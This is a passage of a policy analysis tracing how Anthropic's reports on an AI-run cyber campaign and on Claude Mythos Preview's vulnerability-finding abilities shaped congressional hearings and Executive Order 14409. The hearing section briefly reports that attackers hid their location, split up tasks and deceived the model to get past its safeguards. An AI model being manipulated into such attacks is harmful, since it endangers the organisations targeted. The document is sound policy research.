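Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, responded to the report by publicly calling for tougher regulation of AI. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that Murphy was being "played by people who want regulatory capture". The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture* describes his argument that companies like Anthropic were using questionable studies to frighten politicians into rules that would disadvantage open models, which anyone can download and run. Meta had released such models and so also had a stake in the argument, although LeCun was reportedly about to leave the company.

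The White House AI adviser David Sacks had made the accusation a month before the report, writing on 14 October that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He was replying to a post by Jack Clark of Anthropic and could not have been judging evidence about GTG-1002. Sacks, one of the administration's main voices on AI, already had a reason to discount the report when it appeared.

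The policies Anthropic then asked for served its interests but did not amount to the plan that LeCun alleged. Graham wanted Congress to give CAISI's testing of models a basis in law and to create better channels for AI companies and the government to share information about attacks. He also asked for continued limits on exports of advanced chips to China, and his written statement endorsed rules that would make the largest developers disclose how they test for national security risks. None of this would ban or directly restrict open models. The chip controls would, however, hold back Chinese developers, which compete with Anthropic and have released some of the best open models.

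### The hearing of 17 December

On 26 November, thirteen days after the report, Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify. Garbarino said that a foreign adversary had for the first time used a commercial AI system to run nearly an entire cyber operation with minimal human involvement, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO called to testify on Chinese AI cyberattack* (2025). The committee also invited Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, and Eddy Zervigon, whose company sells protection against future quantum computers that could break today's encryption. Graham and Hansen testified in place of Amodei and Kurian, alongside Zervigon and Coates.

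Two subcommittees held the hearing jointly, and it covered much more than the report, including quantum computing, cloud services, skilled immigration and the electricity that data centres use. The report came up throughout, and some members described the campaign in stronger terms than Anthropic had. Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, called it an attack "against our country", and Andy Ogles, the Tennessee Republican who presided, called it an intentional attack to undermine the United States. Graham's written statement described the targets as "foreign governments and global companies". Some of the companies may well have been American, but neither the report nor Graham said so.

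The toughest questions for Graham were about safeguards. Magaziner asked why Anthropic had needed about two weeks to notice the attack, and why a request to find security weaknesses had not raised an alarm at once. Graham replied that the attackers had hidden their location, split up the work and deceived the model. Two Republicans asked about the government's connection to the company. Josh Brecheen of Oklahoma asked which part of the Department of Homeland Security had worked with Anthropic, and Dale Strong of Alabama asked how much the department could see of such incidents. Graham could not answer either question. Nobody asked him how Anthropic knew that the attackers were Chinese, or how much Claude's errors had hindered them.

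The members themselves mostly asked for measures they already supported. Shri Thanedar, a Michigan Democrat, wanted a ten-year renewal of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from liability for sharing information about threats and was due to expire on 30 January. He and Magaziner attacked President Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell advanced AI chips to China. Magaziner also suggested national baseline standards for safeguards in commercial AI products, the closest anyone came to proposing a new rule in response to the report. In a written statement, Bennie Thompson, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government's civilian cybersecurity agency had lost hundreds of employees that year and said he hoped its officials would testify soon.

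Ogles ended by calling the moment a "wake-up call" and proposing a bipartisan working group with industry. LaCasse noted in *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing* that no one presented a concrete legislative proposal. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity Thought Bubble* (2025), published the same day, concluded that members of both parties knew they had a problem but were still working out how to regulate it. Neither these accounts nor the transcript mentions a bill or an agency rule based on the report.

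Members' written follow-up questions suggest that little of the interest lasted. The committee sent its letter to Zervigon on 12 February 2026. The printed record contains only one question for Graham, from the Virginia Democrat James Walkinshaw, about quantum computing. Graham used his answer to ask again for a permanent CAISI, information-sharing channels and chip controls, so Congress had evidently not yet provided them.

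### What the report caused

The report clearly led the committee to seek Amodei's testimony. The committee sent letters within two weeks asking about this particular campaign, and at the hearing Ogles thanked Anthropic for a report that had "put a light on where we are at". The letters are stronger evidence of the report's influence than his thanks, because politicians are usually polite to witnesses they have invited.

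The committee might have held a hearing on emerging technology that winter even without Anthropic's report. According to Legis1, a site that tracks Congress, Garbarino had already chaired a hearing on securing AI in June 2025, and two of the three topics in the title of December's hearing had nothing to do with Claude. But without the report, Anthropic would probably not have been the first witness, and a Chinese attack would not have been the main example.

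The case also allows a rough comparison between private briefing and publicity. Anthropic says it coordinated with the authorities during its ten-day investigation in September, about seven weeks before it told the public, but the committee wrote to Amodei only after publication. This fits the idea that publicity reaches legislators whom private briefings miss. However, the authorities may never have passed the information to Congress. The House also held no votes between 19 September and 12 November, largely because of a government shutdown, so even a well-informed committee would have had trouble arranging a hearing.

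Executive branch policy moved away from what Anthropic wanted. Between the report and the hearing, Trump approved the chip sales to China and signed an executive order against state AI laws that his administration considered burdensome. Graham warned in his written statement that looser chip controls could let China build models as good at hacking as American ones, without American safeguards. Trump had his own reasons for both decisions, so officials may not have ignored the report, but a public account of Chinese spies using an American model was not enough to change the administration's course.

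On this evidence, the case drew attention but did not lead to a rule. Members of both parties took the problem seriously, and several proposals were ready to use, but the political stream in Kingdon's account was missing. The White House wanted less regulation, and the legislators who wanted more had not agreed on what it should contain.

It is harder to judge whether the episode prepared officials for the April 2026 warning. Graham had told the subcommittees that the attackers used no fundamentally new techniques but that models might soon be capable of them. Members who heard him in December would have had some context when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview less than four months later. They had also heard the case for government testing, which is central to the executive order that followed. This overlap is weak evidence that the hearing influenced the order, because CAISI was already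 testing Anthropic's models before the hearing and the order came from the White House, not the subcommittees.

Sceptics were also better prepared by April. Officials who distrusted Anthropic had already heard it accused of regulatory capture, and they could point to an earlier warning for which the company had kept most of the evidence private.

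## The Claude Mythos Preview announcement: its claims and the checks on them

The existence of Claude Mythos Preview, the model behind Anthropic's next warning, became public by accident. On 26 March 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had left a draft blog post in an unsecured, publicly searchable data store. In the draft, the company said it believed that a new model called Claude Mythos posed unprecedented cybersecurity risks. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* that the store held close to 3,000 files. Anthropic confirmed that some customers were already testing the model and called it "a step change" in performance. Shares in cybersecurity companies fell after the story, although Anthropic had not yet published any evidence.

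Anthropic had written the leaked draft for publication, so it deserves little of the extra trust that leaked documents often deserve when their writers did not expect outsiders to read them. The leak matters more for the timing test, because officials could have read about the model twelve days before the announcement. Measuring a government's response from 7 April therefore starts slightly too late.

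On 7 April, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced Claude Mythos Preview and a programme for using it defensively. Like OpenAI with GPT-2, Anthropic held the model back from the public. It chose a restricted release, giving the model only to selected users because of what others might do with it. The eleven launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

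Anthropic promised these users up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. After using the credits, they would pay $25 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $125 per million output tokens, five times the price of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's next-best model. The company also disclosed that it had been discussing the model's abilities with US officials, so at least some of them had a private source of information before the White House acted.

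### The claims and the published evidence

Anthropic worded its main claim in two ways. In one version, the model had found thousands of serious flaws, "including some in every major operating system and web browser". In the other, it had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, many of them critical, in every major operating system and every major browser. A zero-day vulnerability is a flaw that the software's maker does not know about and has not fixed. The second version sounds bigger because the first would be true even if the model had found only one serious flaw in each of those products and thousands elsewhere.

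Anthropic also claimed that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting such flaws. It predicted that these abilities would soon spread, possibly to people not committed to using them safely, and that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security could be severe.

The main evidence came in a technical post by Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, which described a handful of flaws in detail. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an outsider crash any machine running the system. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was 16 years old, and automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without detecting it. Carlini and colleagues conceded that the FFmpeg flaw was not critical and would be hard to exploit. A third,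 in the operating system FreeBSD, could give an outsider complete control of a server.

Carlini and colleagues also compared Mythos Preview with its predecessor, Opus 4.6, on a set of Firefox flaws that Mozilla had already fixed. Opus 4.6 had produced a working attack twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. This is probably the post's most informative result for a government, because finding a flaw helps defenders and attackers alike, but turning it into an attack mainly helps attackers. They also gave an anecdote about Anthropic engineers without formal security training who asked the model for an attack in the evening and found a working one the next morning, but they did not report how often such requests failed.

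Anthropic withheld everything else because more than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, and security researchers normally keep such details private until a fix exists. The post instead contained cryptographic hashes, which are short strings of characters computed from a document. When Anthropic later publishes the document, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company had the document in April. The hashes commit Anthropic to what it wrote, but they cover only the flaws with a published hash and don't show that any of them is serious.

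The claim of "thousands" of serious flaws was partly an extrapolation. Human experts had reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. Carlini and colleagues wrote that if this rate held for the rest, Anthropic had found over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more of high severity. But the company sent the experts the flaws that looked most severe first, so the 198 were probably not a representative sample.

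### Tests by the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had access to the model and published its own results that spring in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, which covers two kinds of test. In the first, the model had to break into a deliberately flawed system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete the institute's expert-level tasks of this kind before April 2025. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at these tasks.

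The second kind of test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, from first survey to full takeover. The institute estimated that the attack would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It failed to finish a second simulation, built around industrial control systems, but it got stuck in the ordinary office computing part rather than in the control systems themselves.

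These networks were easier targets than most real ones because nobody was defending them, they lacked common security tools, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm. The AI Security Institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once it had access to the network. The institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

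In May, UK AISI tested a newer version, which finished the first simulation in six of ten attempts and the second in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). With only ten attempts each, the rise from three to six on the first simulation could easily be chance. Finishing the second simulation at all is better evidence of improvement. UK AISI also found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed about as well on its cyber tests as the original Mythos Preview, so Anthropic's forecast that others would catch up was coming true within weeks.

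This was the most useful check of the spring for a government, because a public body designed it and Anthropic did not grade the results. But it measured only the model's skill at attacking, and provides no evidence of how many unknown flaws Anthropic had found in real software.

### Counts from Mozilla and the Glasswing partners

Mozilla had direct evidence on that question because it had to fix the flaws itself. Its developers used an early version of Mythos Preview to search Firefox for vulnerabilities, and Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 that the model had found, according to the Mozilla post quoted in Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026). An earlier search with Opus 4.6 had led to 22 fixes, but the two searches may have differed in scope and effort, so the twelvefold difference is not a clean comparison of the models. Mozilla accepted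 and fixed all 271, though some were weaknesses in back-up defences that would not by themselves let an attacker take over a computer.

In its first progress report, on 22 May, Anthropic said that about 50 partners had together found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) repeated the figure on 2 June, when the company added about 150 organisations to the programme. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, accounted for 400 of these flaws. Most of the rest have no public breakdown, and outsiders have to rely on the partners' own reports.

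The figures for open-source software are easier to examine. By 22 May, Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 projects, and Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible flaws, rating 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Six outside security firms, with some help from Anthropic, checked 1,752 of these. They found that 90.6% were real flaws, but confirmed only 62.4% as high or critical.

This second figure is much lower than the 89% agreement in April. The two measures are not identical, but far more than 62% should have kept their rating if the model had rated the larger sample as accurately as the first 198 reports. Mythos Preview evidently overrated the severity of many flaws. Even so, if 62.4% of the 6,202 are serious, Anthropic had found nearly 3,900 serious flaws in open-source software alone, which is consistent with the claim of "thousands".

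### The objections in April

The first objections appeared before any of those counts existed. Critics pointed out that Anthropic had not broken down its headline number by product or by how thoroughly each flaw had been checked. They also noted that the model's system card, the developer's report on its tests and risks, devoted only a few of its roughly 245 pages to cybersecurity.

Counting pages is a weak argument, because Anthropic had put the detail in the separate technical post. The complaint about the number of flaws was stronger. Anthropic did not describe the flaws because it needed to protect unpatched software, but it could have published a table of how many it had found, checked and reported without endangering anyone, and it did publish one in May.

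Stanislav Fort raised a more technical objection in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. Fort founded AISLE, a company that runs its own AI system for finding software flaws, so he had a commercial reason to argue that nobody needs Mythos. He accepted that Anthropic's results were real but argued that much cheaper models could do a good part of the same analysis.

Fort took the faulty function from FreeBSD, added some explanation of how outside data reaches it, and asked eight small or cheap models to look for security flaws. All eight found the flaw. The smallest uses 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs $0.11 per million tokens. The OpenBSD flaw was harder, and only one of the eight reconstructed it fully.

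As Fort himself wrote, this does not show that small models could have made Anthropic's discoveries, though many people took it that way. The core of FreeBSD contains about 35,000 files, and most of the work is deciding which few lines deserve attention. Fort gave the models only those lines and asked them to find something wrong, so a model that called every piece of code dangerous would have had a perfect score.

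A reader soon raised this problem, and Fort tested for it. He gave six of the models the function both before and after FreeBSD's repair, three times each. All six found the flaw in the old code every time, but five also reported a flaw in the repaired code at least once, and three did so every time. False alarms at that rate would make a search useless. Even a scanner that wrongly flagged 1% of 35,000 files would produce 350 false alarms for someone to investigate.

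Fort answered that cheap models make up for weaker judgement by covering more code. If a scan costs almost nothing, nobody has to guess where to look, and further checks can filter out false alarms. Fort's *System Over Model* describes a scanner built on this idea, which used the smallest model in OpenAI's GPT-5.4 range to read every file in the core of FreeBSD, one at a time, in about ten hours. All his experiments that weekend cost less than $100, while Anthropic had spent up to $20,000 on its search of OpenBSD.

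The scan covered the whole codebase and left hundreds of findings, many of them wrong. Fort's team reviewed the 30 to 40 highest-ranked and reported several real bugs that earlier reviewers had missed, at least one of which a FreeBSD maintainer confirmed. However, this scan was not how Fort rediscovered Anthropic's best-known FreeBSD flaw. He ran the scanner on just the file that contained it, and each of the six models he tried found the flaw in at least one of three runs. Because the scanner reads each file separately, including the other 35,000 files would not have stopped it from noticing the flaw, but it would have added false findings alongside the correct one.

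In *System Over Model, Tested*, the independent researcher clearbluejar ran Fort's scanner with two open models on about 50 FreeBSD files, including the one with the flaw. Both models missed the flaw at first, but on repeated runs one found it every time and the other found it in 11 of 14 tries, so the misses were mostly bad luck. The false alarms were more persistent. One full scan produced 30 findings, and a manual check showed that 29 were wrong. An extra filtering stage cut the list to five.

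Fort seems right that finding the flaws did not depend on Mythos Preview alone, and that much of the result comes from the software around a model. He was less persuasive on the danger, because by his own account none of the small models thought of the step that let Mythos Preview turn the FreeBSD flaw into a working attack, though he gave them no tools to experiment with. His results would still not reassure a security official, because if cheap models that anyone can download can find old flaws in operating systems, the problem is wider than Anthropic suggested, and withholding one model does less to contain it.

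### Patches and attacks by November 2026

By autumn, the debate had moved from whether the flaws were real to whether anyone was fixing them. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, a review for the security company VulnCheck, Garrity (2026) counted 26,153 claimed findings in early September. Anthropic's public ledger listed only 2,736 of them, including 202 marked as fixed and 245 as withdrawn. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that two months later Garrity had counted 217 fixed out of 37,966 claimed, or about 0.6%.

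That percentage makes the programme look worse than it was. The larger number counts what Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) calls candidates, which include every crash or suspected flaw the model produced before anyone checked it. Software makers cannot fix flaws that nobody has reported to them. Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026) showed 5,087 flaws reported to 680 open-source projects by 2 November, of which 629, or about 12%, had patches. In May, 97 of 1,596 had patches, or 6%, according to figures The Decoder took from Anthropic's chart. Anthropic's November total is nearly three times Garrity's, perhaps because the company also looks for repairs that projects make without announcing them.

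The model made flaws easier to find but did little to speed up repairs. Even by Anthropic's count, seven of every eight reported flaws had no known patch. Some reports were recent, but Anthropic had acknowledged in May that volunteer maintainers were overloaded and that some had asked it to slow down.

Companies that fix their own products moved more quickly. Microsoft fixed nearly 1,000 flaws in its September update, about ten times the usual monthly number, and more than 1,400 in October, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). Microsoft credited AI-driven searching, though not Mythos in particular. Anthropic's own estimate for its partners had by then grown to at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. That estimate comes from a survey of some of the partners, and nobody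 outside the programme can check it.

The great majority of the more than 4,000 flaws that Microsoft fixed in the first ten months of 2026 have no record of use in an attack. Hackaday cites an analysis that found that only 26 Microsoft flaws were added that year to the list of exploited vulnerabilities kept by CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency. The list leaves out attacks that nobody has noticed, and the count would be low both if the early warning had worked and if the danger had been smaller than Anthropic feared.

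There were exceptions. In October, attackers were exploiting a critical flaw that researchers had used Mythos to find in a file-sharing program (Paganini, 2026, *Anthropic Mythos Found A Bug in Rejetto HFS*). A flaw that Anthropic reported in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, received a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. Hackaday's column of 6 November reported no mass attacks on it so far, but some widely used versions of Linux still lacked the fix two weeks after it became available. The column also reported that OpenAI had used an unreleased model to find hundreds of flaws in Linux.

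Anthropic's central claim had therefore held up. Mythos Preview found thousands of real and serious flaws, though it rated many as more severe than they were. There was good public evidence that it found flaws in the major open-source operating systems and browsers, such as Linux and Firefox, but the evidence for closed-source products still came largely from Anthropic and its partners. The comparison with skilled humans was still unproven against a defended network. The forecast that rivals would soon have similar abilities was correct and, if anything, cautious. Attacks on these flaws had not yet caused the severe harm that Anthropic feared.

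Much of this evidence came too late for the officials who acted that spring. The president signed his order on frontier models eight weeks after the announcement, when the public record consisted mainly of Anthropic's own posts, UK AISI's tests, Mozilla's count and Glasswing's first findings, most of which were still unpatched.

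## From the Mythos announcement to Executive Order 14409

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, the US government was officially trying to stop using the company's products. In late February, President Trump had told every federal agency to stop working with Anthropic. Later that day, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, according to a Wall Street Journal article, *A 'Vibe Battle' Shattered Pentagon's Tie with Anthropic* (2026). The label, which the government rarely uses against an American company, threatened Anthropic's business with firms that also sell to the Pentagon, such as Amazon and Microsoft.

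The dispute was about contract terms, not Mythos. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for "any lawful purpose", while Anthropic wanted the agreement to rule out autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, as Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* explains. Military contractors were first told to purge Anthropic's products. Within a month they learned they could ignore those instructions for now, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Anthropic challenged the designation in court, but in the week of the Mythos announcement a federal appeals court declined to suspend it.

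This feud makes it less likely that officials took Anthropic's warning on trust, or acted on it as a favour to the company. Nor was the White House looking for a reason to regulate. On 20 March, it had published a legislative framework that aimed to give American AI companies largely free rein, according to GZERO Media's *Could Mythos prompt Trump admin U-turn on AI regulation?*

### What officials knew before the announcement

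Anthropic briefed senior officials across the government on the model's full capabilities before releasing it outside the company, a spokesperson said in heise online's *US government met with AI manufacturers before Mythos preview rollout*. The briefings covered how the model could help both attackers and defenders.

On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met the heads of some of the largest American banks at the Treasury. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) names the chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs among those summoned. Bessent and Powell wanted to ensure that the banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were protecting their systems. Some of Bloomberg's sources took Powell's presence as a sign that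 the officials were concerned about the whole financial system, not the administration's quarrel with Anthropic.

Many of the executives were already in Washington for an industry meeting, so the meeting with Bessent and Powell was less dramatic than the word "summoned" suggests. Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House National Economic Council, confirmed this on television, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). Even so, Bessent and Powell are very unlikely to have arranged the meeting in response to an announcement made the same day. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell inferred that it was "undoubtedly a reflection" of Anthropic's earlier discussions with the government, and the timing supports that inference.

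Vice President JD Vance also held a conference call with the heads of the leading AI companies, including Amodei, Altman and Musk. *How Anthropic's Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos* (Ramkumar, Schwartz and Andrews, 2026), a Wall Street Journal article, gives the fullest account of the call. Vance said that the new models could start cyberattacks on small-town banks, hospitals and water plants, and that local governments weren't equipped to handle such attacks. In February 2025 he had told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". According to Ramkumar and colleagues, a White House briefing before the call had helped change his mind.

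The date of the call is uncertain. Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026) cites a CNBC report that Vance and Bessent questioned the company heads roughly a week before the Mythos release. TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs* places the call after the announcement, in the week when Bloomberg reported that unauthorised users had accessed Mythos. A single call seems more likely than two, because the lists of participants largely overlap and Ramkumar and colleagues describe a call with so many chief executives as rare.

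If CNBC is right, the announcement cannot have prompted the call, although Fortune had published the leaked draft about Mythos several days earlier. If TheWrap is right, Vance had seen two weeks of headlines by the time of the call. Either way, the only stated source of his alarm is a private briefing that people described to reporters anonymously.

The bank meeting was private, but within three days Bloomberg and Reuters had reported it and Hassett was discussing it on Fox News. People who had doubted Anthropic's account of the model could now read that the Treasury and the Federal Reserve took it seriously. Hassett also said that Anthropic had agreed to hold back the public release "until our officials have figured everything out", whereas Anthropic had presented the restricted release as its own decision.

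### Access to Mythos, April and early May

The first practical question was whether the government could itself use the model. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that by mid-April the White House and Anthropic were discussing how to deploy Mythos in federal agencies despite the blacklisting. Officials who disliked the company conceded that its tools could help national security, or harm it in the wrong hands.

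Ten days after the announcement, the president's staff were still handling the response. On 17 April, Amodei met Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. Axios' *Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* (2026) quotes a Trump adviser who said that everyone had been complaining and that the matter had gone up to Wiles so she could hear Amodei out and judge how much of it was true. Both sides agreed to keep the Pentagon dispute separate. The White House called the conversation "introductory, productive, and constructive", but Trump told reporters he had "no idea" it had taken place, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's Amodei meets Wiles and Bessent at the White House*.

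Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026) reported on 28 April that OpenAI and Anthropic had briefed staff of the House Homeland Security Committee, which had questioned Anthropic about Chinese hackers in December. The briefing was one of the first for legislators on the new models. It came three weeks after the public announcement and even longer after the executive branch was briefed.

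By the end of April, the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies get around the supply chain designation, according to Axios' *White House workshops plan to bring back Anthropic* (2026). Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, led the government's response to Mythos. While the White House drafted the guidance, officials asked Anthropic not to give more companies access to the model. One reported reason was that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve both those companies and the government. Anthropic denied this in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) and said it was still discussing additional users with the administration.

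No published rule required Anthropic to comply. In *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, Kahn (2026) called the arrangement a kind of ad hoc licensing for one model. He noted that the government did not apply the same scrutiny when OpenAI widened access to the comparable GPT-5.5.

### The draft order and its opponents

On 4 May, the New York Times reported that the White House was considering an executive order to create a working group of officials and technology executives. One proposal was a government review process for new models, according to Bloomberg's *White House Weighs AI Working Group, Model Testing, NYT Reports* (2026). Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* explains that some officials wanted a weaker system that would let the government see new models first but not block them. The White House had already described early plans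 to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

The next day, the Commerce Department announced that its testing body, CAISI, would test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI under new agreements. Within days, CAISI staff were told to take the web page down, with no explanation, according to Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026).

On 6 May, Hassett said on Fox Business that future AI models might go through a process "just like an FDA drug". The Food and Drug Administration can block the sale of a new medicine, so the comparison implied that AI models would need a licence. Critics of regulation objected at once. Wiles wrote on X that the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers". Hassett then told CNBC that nobody was thinking of creating "a giant new bureaucracy to approve AIs".

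The administration was divided partly over whether the alarm was justified. Bessent's faction took the risk seriously and wanted an order. David Sacks, the investor who had accused Anthropic of fear-mongering the previous October, led the resistance. He had stepped down as the White House AI adviser in late March but still co-chaired the president's council of science advisers. Fortune's *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO* (2026) reported in April that Sacks thought this particular warning was more real than not, but he objected to the reaction. He said on his podcast that people were treating Mythos like "some existential threat", and that it wasn't one as long as everyone used the new tools to strengthen their defences.

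Sacks also argued that rules for American companies would not address the problem, because Chinese models would have advanced cyber capabilities within about six months. That forecast is a good reason for a government to repair its own systems quickly, but a weaker reason not to examine American models, which would usually reach the same level first.

Officials also disagreed about who should do the testing. The Commerce Department wanted to keep leading it through CAISI, while the intelligence agencies wanted to take it over. Kahn points out that CAISI's experts may not have access to classified information or to the more advanced cyber expertise elsewhere in the government. A similar dispute over jurisdiction and skills followed NSDD-145, when Congress kept the NSA from taking charge of unclassified government computers.

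Anthropic and OpenAI indicated that they favoured voluntary testing. People at the leading companies told Axios that cooperating would help them avoid stricter measures later. Trump's supporters were split. In the week of the planned signing, his former adviser Steve Bannon and more than 60 others on the populist right urged the president to test and approve powerful models before release, which went further than anything in the draft.

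### The cancelled signing

The White House invited the leaders of five AI companies to a signing ceremony on the afternoon of 21 May but cancelled it about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying to Washington. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

Sacks, Musk and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had all spoken to the president since the previous evening, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Earlier that week, Sacks had attended official briefings on the order and reportedly said he would not oppose it. He then told Trump that voluntary testing could work as a licence in practice and delay American releases, and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory. Musk's company, xAI, had signed a testing agreement with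 CAISI about two weeks earlier, so it evidently accepted some government testing.

The cancellation had other possible explanations. Politico reported that some chief executives could not attend and planned to send deputies, which would have spoiled the ceremony. One of Axios' sources said that Trump simply "hates regulation", and another asked why the Treasury would lead work on software flaws when it had no obvious expertise. Several of these explanations may have been true at once. But the president repeated Sacks's argument about China when he publicly explained the cancellation, and the calls came right before it, so this episode passes the tests of timing and testimony better than most events that spring.

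Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, criticised a process in which a few calls could undo weeks of negotiation between agencies. They argued that without an order, the government would still get access to models through private channels, on terms officials set case by case. Frazier had earlier helped to suggest a similar testing period, so they were not neutral about the proposal, but their prediction matches what was already happening with Mythos.

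### What the signed order does

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June, 56 days after the Mythos announcement. The Washington Times (2026) reported that he signed it "quietly". The order deals mainly with defending computer systems and with early access to new models.

On defence, the order gave the Treasury 30 days to form a voluntary "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate searches for software flaws so that participants do not duplicate or obstruct one another's work, confirm which flaws are real, decide which to repair first, and help distribute the patches. This addresses the backlog of unpatched flaws that Project Glasswing had exposed.

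CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, had 30 days to issue Binding Operational Directives, which civilian federal agencies must follow. It also had to help agencies, states and operators of critical infrastructure get defensive tools, including the most capable models where appropriate. Other provisions concern military networks, grants for tools that detect flaws, and the hiring of security specialists. The attorney general must prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

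Early access depends on whether a model counts as a covered frontier model, meaning that its cyber capabilities pass a threshold on a classified test. Several agencies had 60 days to develop the test. The director of the NSA sets the threshold after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The order is less clear about who decides whether a particular model has passed it, referring only to "the Federal Government".

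A developer that takes part would follow roughly these steps:

1. While the model is still under development, the developer asks the government whether it is covered.
2. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The government must protect the developer's secrets and intellectual property.
3. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners that will get early access, with the aim of making critical infrastructure more secure.

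The 30 days therefore come before even a restricted release like Project Glasswing. A developer that refuses to take part faces no penalty. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for releasing AI models.

Publishing the test in full would show rivals and attackers exactly which abilities worry the NSA, but while it is classified, outsiders cannot judge whether the threshold is sensible or whether officials apply it equally to every company. Developers may see their own results, though only "as appropriate".

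The delay changed little between the draft that Gizmodo published and the signed order. The draft allowed the government up to 90 days of access, and the signed order allows 30. The ban on licensing was already in the draft, word for word, so Sacks and his allies did not win it in the final twelve days. Most of the other changes are stylistic, but the order requires the drafting agencies to consult the secretary of commerce, where the draft named only the head of the department's standards institute. This gives Commerce a slightly stronger formal role in a process that the Treasury, the NSA and CISA still lead.

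Cutting the period by two-thirds is still a real concession. Frazier and Rozenshtein had called a 90-day delay a real disadvantage in a fast-moving race, and quoted a critic who said developers had recently released six models in three months. But participation was voluntary in both versions and 90 days was a maximum, so the change only shortened the longest delay the government could request.

### Did the announcement cause the order?

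The government started to respond before the announcement on 7 April. The briefings came before it, the bank meeting took place on the same day, and Vance's call may have been a week earlier, so officials were not acting only on what they read in the news. The order came soon enough after the announcement to be a response to it, and late enough for officials to have written it in between, but this timing does not by itself show that the announcement prompted the order.

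The order names no company or model, but much of it fits Mythos closely. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes AI in the order as an "emerging attack vector", and the danger is almost entirely the one Anthropic had described, that models can find and exploit software flaws. The order does not address biological weapons, self-replication or deception, all of which figured in the Biden administration's Executive Order 14110. Its sequence of access, from government to trusted partners to everyone else, resembles Anthropic's approach in April.

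The order says that defensive tools should reach "rural hospitals, community banks, and local utilities", a phrase that may be a clue to the private route. Vance worried about nearly the same institutions on his call, and they are not on Anthropic's list of launch partners, which were mostly very large companies. The resemblance might be a coincidence, since small institutions with weak defences are a standard concern in cybersecurity. But if the phrase does come from Vance or his staff, it links the order to someone who became alarmed after a briefing.

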